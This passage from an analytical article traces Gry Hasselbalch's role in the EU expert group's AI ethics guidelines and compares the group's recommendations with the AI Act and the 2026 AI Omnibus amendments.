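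The recommendation calls for someone else to hold the discussion that Metzinger and Bergmann had already organised in their workshops, and it draws no red line itself. In *Culture by design*, Hasselbalch mentions a stronger proposal from the same report, for new laws where the risks are high, such as for mass citizen scoring and autonomous weapons. Pachl, who was jointly responsible with Bonefeld-Dahl for drafting the recommendations, was less satisfied. She later told EUobserver that the part on regulation "ended up being a rather watered-down part of the overall report".

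### Ethics bodies as places to negotiate

Hasselbalch's research helps explain her relaxed attitude to the label. In *Making sense of data ethics* (2019), she argues that data ethics committees are "open-ended spaces of negotiation", where interest groups compete to define what counts as ethical. The article came out on 13 June 2019, but she wrote it before the final guidelines appeared, so she did not devise the theory to defend them.

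Hasselbalch starts from the philosopher James Moor's 1985 argument that computers create "policy vacuums", situations that existing rules don't cover. People then have to work out what they value before they can write new rules. In her view, this happened in Europe around the GDPR. Officials and politicians had a new law on personal data but felt it did not answer every question, so they set up ethics committees to deal with the rest. Such committees can prompt new laws, technical standards, company policies and education, but they do not replace law.

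She calls her approach to studying them a "data ethics of power". She examines who gains power over whom through the collection and use of data, and under what conditions they negotiate it. She wants to expose these relations so that people can change them. Besides the state, the traditional focus of worries about surveillance, she studies companies that gain power by amassing data. She also treats technical design as political. Facebook, for instance, built its systems to share users' data with outside firms, which made the Cambridge Analytica scandal possible.

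The GDPR negotiations also gave Hasselbalch an example of industry and civil society taking the same side. When legislators proposed an age limit of 16, some civil society advocates joined American technology companies in opposing it, arguing that it would restrict young people's access to education and social life. At the last minute, legislators let member states lower the limit to 13. Hasselbalch had previously worked on children's internet use, and the case may help explain her impatience with accounts that set industry against civil society. A critic could instead see it as an example of companies getting what they wanted with the help of respectable allies.

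If ethics guidelines are one stage in a long negotiation, then keeping mass scoring on the agenda matters more than the heading it appears under. The EU later prohibited some uses of AI in the AI Act, which fits this view better than the fear that ethical debate would replace legislation. But the theory offers no way to tell a productive negotiation from ethics washing while it is still going on, since both consist of meetings, drafts and compromises. Longer talks also benefit a company that is content with the existing rules, but not the people its product harms.

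### Studying her own group

Hasselbalch describes her method as "ethnographically informed", meaning she takes part in the events she studies. For *Making sense of data ethics*, she also drew on conversations with nine decision-makers, advisers and civil servants, whom she kept anonymous so they could speak more freely. She discloses in the text that she sat on both the Danish and the European expert groups, although the journal's formal statement declares no competing interests.

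By taking part, Hasselbalch gathered material that official minutes tend to leave out. She recounts a working group meeting in October 2018 at which members argued about using Google Docs. Some objected that Google did not comply properly with European data protection law, while others thought the discussion a waste of time. "These are just tools!" one of them exclaimed. She doesn't name the group, but EUobserver describes the same quarrel at one of the expert group's first meetings and reports that the members eventually chose a different system. Hasselbalch uses the incident to show that ethical questions also come up when they aren't on the agenda. It is a good example because the members had to decide for themselves how much convenience to give up for a principle.

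The method is less useful for the dispute over red lines. *Culture by design* relies mostly on published documents and public minutes. It mentions that people outside the group kept questioning the members' interests, but it does not discuss the red lines, the ultimatum or the threats to withdraw. It presents the human-centric approach as the way to resolve the conflicts it does cover, such as that between privacy and the demand for data. Professional secrecy may have limited what Hasselbalch could publish, and because she considered the outcome a success, she had less reason than Metzinger to revisit the argument. She is more candid in her blog posts, but she doesn't say there who asked for what either. A data ethics of power is supposed to make the conditions of a negotiation visible, but the main sources on this one are the members who spoke to journalists.

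## From the group's reports to the AI Act

When the guidelines came out in April 2019, the European Commission welcomed them and encouraged companies to apply them, but it still resisted calls for a new law. Smuha and the legal scholar Karen Yeung give a political reason in their chapter *The European Union's AI Act* (2025). The GDPR had only begun to apply in May 2018, and officials could not present it as outdated so soon. Technology companies were also warning that regulation would push Europe further behind. Both writers took part in the process they describe, Yeung as a member of the expert group.

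The group's recommendations, published that June, went further than the Commission had. The members called for "a risk-based approach to AI policy-making", with stricter rules for systems that could do more harm to individuals or society. For uses with "unacceptable" risks, they wanted a precautionary approach, which lets governments restrict something before anyone has proved it dangerous. They thought public bodies should have to follow the guidelines. For companies, they asked the Commission to consider compulsory assessments, stakeholder consultation, oversight before a system is in use, and effective redress.

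A few weeks later Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president-elect, promised legislation on "the human and ethical implications of Artificial Intelligence". The timing suggests that the group's recommendations may have prompted her, but Smuha and Yeung, who have reason to credit the group, write that nobody will ever know whether they did.

### A white paper without bans

Von der Leyen had promised to regulate AI within her first 100 days in office. Within that time, on 19 February 2020, the Commission published a white paper that set out plans for a law and asked the public to comment. It proposed new duties only for high-risk AI systems, based on the seven requirements. Providers would have to show beforehand that these systems met the rules, as makers of toys and radio equipment already do for their products.

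Ten months after the group's members had settled for "critical concerns" instead of "red lines", the Commission's plan for a law had no equivalent of either and no class for uses that the EU should forbid. According to Smuha and Yeung, the Commission ignored the group's advice on unacceptable harm altogether and largely overlooked its concern for democracy and the rule of law.

### Hasselbalch's criticism of the strategy

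The Commission published the white paper together with a five-year digital plan and a data strategy. Hasselbalch reviewed the three together on her think tank's site, DataEthics.eu (2020). She welcomed the emphasis on the human-centric approach and the seven requirements, but objected that the Commission treated ethics mainly as compliance and risk management while planning investment and infrastructure for the uptake of AI in general.

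She found that the white paper had only three concrete plans for trustworthy AI beyond legal compliance. The Commission would turn the assessment list into a training kit, promote responsible data management, and promote ethical principles in international forums. The data strategy, by contrast, had plans for European cloud providers, systems for pooling data, and shared "data spaces" in nine fields, including health, farming and finance.

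Public procurement is her clearest example. The group had recommended that governments use their purchasing power to get trustworthy AI, "not just AI", as she puts it. The Commission planned to encourage public bodies to buy AI but left out the condition that it be trustworthy. Under the group's version, a hospital buying a diagnostic system would have to ask how doctors can overrule it and whether anyone has tested it for bias. The omission is hard to excuse because the condition would have needed no new fund.

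Her other examples, which did need money, included tools for detecting bias in government decisions, systems with a means of redress built in from the start, and the research network on trustworthy AI that she had supported in 2019. She argued that ethical AI "does not come on its own". Methods for human oversight and for using less personal data were still experimental, so even if a law required human oversight, someone would still have to work out how to build it. Developers were also not aware of the ethical questions, and computer science students did not consider them.

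Hasselbalch saw a precedent in data privacy, where users had been left to manage their own rights and developers had treated privacy as an afterthought. She did credit the data strategy with some good ideas on personal data, including a stronger right to move data between services.

Smuha noted in 2019 that the group had recommended a single European market for trustworthy AI. Hasselbalch complained that the Commission wanted the market but treated trustworthiness as an add-on. She is persuasive about the imbalance but underrates the demand that a law can create, since companies that have to check for bias will pay for ways to do it. Smuha and Yeung do expect "flourishing new markets" around the AI Act, but for services that help companies show compliance, which is closer to what Hasselbalch feared than to what she wanted.

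In June 2019 she answered the charge of ethics washing by pointing to the group's call for red lines. Eight months later the Commission had dropped the idea, at least for the time being, but her review does not mention the missing bans. Her own criticism was mostly about investment, and for the legal side she referred readers to an analysis by Nicolas Kayser-Bril of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch.

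### What the law took up

The bans returned in April 2021, when the Commission proposed an AI Act that prohibited uses posing "unacceptable" risk. In December 2022 the Council, which represents national governments, asked for a narrower definition of AI and more exceptions, including one for national security. The European Parliament wanted broader protection, and in June 2023 it called for remedies, more bans, and compulsory assessments of the effect on fundamental rights. ChatGPT had become popular in the meantime, so the Council and Parliament also added duties for the general-purpose models behind such products. The EU adopted the law in spring 2024.

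Legislators acknowledged the guidelines in Recital 27 of the AI Act. A recital is an explanatory paragraph at the start of an EU law that can help courts interpret the law but imposes no duties. Recital 27 describes the group's seven requirements as "seven non-binding ethical principles" that should serve as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. Legislators encourage companies, researchers and standards bodies to take the principles into account "as appropriate".

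The binding duties are in the articles on high-risk systems. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check their data for quality and bias, keep technical records, explain the system to the organisations that use it, and make human oversight possible. The systems must also be accurate, robust and secure. Smuha and Yeung call these duties "akin to" the requirements in the guidelines. The main exception is the requirement of societal and environmental well-being, which has no corresponding duty of its own.

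The duties apply to certain regulated products and to listed uses in eight areas, such as education, employment, policing and migration. A provider can still decide that a system on the list poses no significant risk, but has to justify the decision and register the system.

The table compares the two reports with the AI Act and draws mainly on Smuha and Yeung's account. The last column refers only to the Act.

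| Subject in the group's reports | What the AI Act contains | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The seven requirements as a whole | A recital recommending them for voluntary codes and standards | Non-binding |
| Oversight, robustness, data quality, transparency | Duties on high-risk systems only | Binding |
| Assessment of effects on fundamental rights | A duty on public bodies and private providers of public services that use high-risk systems | Weakened |
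| Citizen scoring | A ban on scoring that leads to certain kinds of unfair treatment | Binding, but limited |
| Covert AI | A duty to tell people they are dealing with a machine, with exceptions | Binding |
| Autonomous weapons | An exclusion for purely military and defence systems | Absent |
| A childhood without monitoring | Some bans and high-risk duties that protect children, but no general right | Weakened |
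| Personal control of data | No new system; the GDPR continues to apply | Absent |
| A research network | No provision | Absent |

The AI Act bans citizen scoring, which rates people on their behaviour or personal characteristics, only if it leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. A city that cut someone's housing benefit over a low score for their behaviour on social media would probably break the rule, but a welfare office that scored claimants on their benefit records could argue that its scoring was justified. The ban falls well short of a red line, though it is not far from the group's final guidelines, which also accepted scoring with a clear justification.

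The AI Act's rule on covert AI requires chatbots and similar systems to identify themselves as AI unless this is obvious, with an exception for some systems used against crime. The rule is close to the law Hasselbalch suggested in her 2018 post for the AI Alliance. But covert AI was also one of the group's critical concerns, so the similarity does not show that the rule came from her.

The Act does not apply to systems used only for military or defence purposes, and it leaves national security to the member states. It therefore does not cover autonomous weapons, the concern on which the guidelines came closest to setting a red line.

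**Children.** The Act bans emotion recognition in schools and AI that exploits people's vulnerability because of their age. Systems that decide on admissions, evaluate learning or watch for cheating in tests count as high-risk. Hasselbalch wanted to keep such monitoring out of childhood, but the Act allows schools to monitor pupils with AI and regulates how they do it. The Digital Services Act of 2022 meets a small part of her demand by banning online platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling.

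The EU dealt with personal control of data in laws other than the AI Act. The Data Governance Act of 2022 set rules for intermediaries that help people share their data, including for the public good. Hasselbalch had wanted such services, but the law regulates companies that choose to offer them and does not build the infrastructure she had in mind.

The AI Act does not include the research network the group recommended, which is unsurprising because a research network needs funding more than legislation. In 2020 the EU began funding TAILOR, a network of universities and other institutions working on trustworthy AI. TAILOR is close to what the group recommended, but the Commission had been planning to link AI research centres since 2018.

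### How much the guidelines shaped the Act

Hasselbalch's biography on the website of RegHorizon, which organises AI policy conferences, says the guidelines "significantly contributed to the AI Act". The European Commission's biography of her mentions her work on the guidelines but makes no claim about the law.

There is good evidence that the group had some influence on the Act. The Commission drew on the group's seven requirements when it wrote the duties in its white paper, versions of those duties are now law, and legislators cited the group's guidelines in the final text. In Aurora Live's *AI Regulation*, the Act's lead author says the group gave the Commission a broad view of AI and its policy implications when the Act was "not even in the conception phase". The group was therefore an early source of advice, but it did not design the law.

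Smuha and Yeung trace the way the AI Act works to a different origin, the EU's rules on product safety, in particular a 2008 framework for goods such as toys and lifts. Under those rules, lawmakers set broad requirements, private standards bodies work out the technical details, and in most cases manufacturers declare that their own products comply. The Act applies this method to systems that can affect whether someone gets a job, a loan or asylum.

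Most providers of the listed high-risk systems can assess their own compliance. Only some biometric systems need an outside check. Providers also judge whether the remaining risk is "acceptable", although other people bear it. If they follow an official European standard, the law presumes that they comply. CEN and CENELEC, which held the workshop on "Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence" in 2018, are writing the standards. Smuha and Yeung object that these bodies consist mostly of engineers and computer scientists who know little about fundamental rights, and that companies can afford to take part more easily than civil society groups. They also doubt that anyone can translate risks to rights into measurable technical standards.

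As evidence that self-certification works badly, they cite a study by Larson and Jordan, who found that toy recalls over two years were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU than in the United States, where independent testing is compulsory. However, recalls also depend on how hard the authorities look for dangerous toys. Their other example involves outside certification. About 40,000 women in France received breast implants that the company PIP had made with industrial silicone, although a German certifier had approved them. The certifier had to audit the company's quality management but did not have to inspect the implants. The case is a warning for AI because the Act also relies heavily on companies' internal management systems.

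Smuha and Yeung conclude that the Act's principles are "likely to remain primarily aspirational". This is a forecast, because they wrote it before most of the law applied. They do approve of having binding rules. Their criticism carries some weight because both worked on the guidelines and could have presented the Act as a success for the group.

The biography's claim therefore holds for the content of many of the duties, but much less for their enforcement. The group had asked the Commission to consider oversight before a system is in use, but for most high-risk systems the law leaves that check to the provider.

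### The AI Omnibus

In November 2025, before the high-risk duties applied, the Commission proposed changes to the Act. The Parliament approved the changes on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, made these changes and took effect on 27 July.

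The main change is that duties on the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and policing, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. The binding rules closest to the seven requirements will start more than eight and a half years after the guidelines came out. Smuha and Yeung had expected the first evidence on whether the Act works to come at the end of 2026, but evidence on its central duties will now come later.

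Legislators justified the delay by saying that the technical standards were late and that many national authorities were not ready. The first problem follows from the Act's reliance on standards, which Smuha and Yeung had criticised, although the original Act allowed the Commission to issue its own specifications if standards failed to appear.

In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a coalition of digital rights groups called the changes a rollback. Its members included Access Now, which had sat on the expert group. The coalition warned that companies now have a reason to release systems before the new deadline. The final text supports this concern, because systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

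The Omnibus also weakened the duty on AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge that staff need to use AI responsibly. Companies previously had to ensure a sufficient level of it. They now have to "take measures to support" its development, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The Commission and national governments must now help them, which is in line with Hasselbalch's 2019 argument for investment in training.

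Some rules became stricter. From 2 December 2026, the Act also bans AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for general-purpose models, gained powers over more systems. Most of the Act's transparency rules, including the one on covert AI, have applied since 2 August.

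A parallel proposal could affect Hasselbalch's aim of giving people control over their data. The Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* explains that the Commission wants to amend the GDPR and merge several data governance laws. The Parliament and the Council were still negotiating those changes when the AI Omnibus took effect in July.

### Hasselbalch after the expert group

One of the three plans that Hasselbalch had found too modest in 2020 was to promote trustworthy AI internationally. She later worked on this as senior key expert for the EU's international outreach on a human-centric approach to AI. According to RegHorizon's biography, she oversaw the initiative's research and helped the Commission in its dealings with foreign partners on regulation and ethics. The biography also lists her in the working group behind a joint EU-US roadmap on trustworthy AI and risk. She joined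 a Nordic expert group on ethical AI in 2023 and has also advised the German drug and chemicals company Bayer as a member of its bioethics council.

Her research moved towards the environment. She founded an initiative on "data pollution" at the University of Bonn, and in 2025 she and the ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe published *Artificial Intelligence, Power and Sustainability*, a chapter in the same Cambridge handbook as Smuha and Yeung's. They argue that AI cannot help the world become sustainable if it is itself unsustainable, and they point to its carbon emissions, its use of minerals and water, and its effects on disadvantaged people. They single out the guidelines' requirement on societal and environmental well-being, the one with the weakest counterpart in the AI Act's high-risk duties.

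They mention the AI Act only briefly, as a proposal for a uniform legal framework based on "Union values" and levels of risk. They note that in 2023 the Parliament wanted to add transparency about AI's environmental impact, but they don't assess the law or repeat Hasselbalch's objection that the EU was reducing ethics to compliance. No public comment by Hasselbalch on the AI Omnibus has been found.
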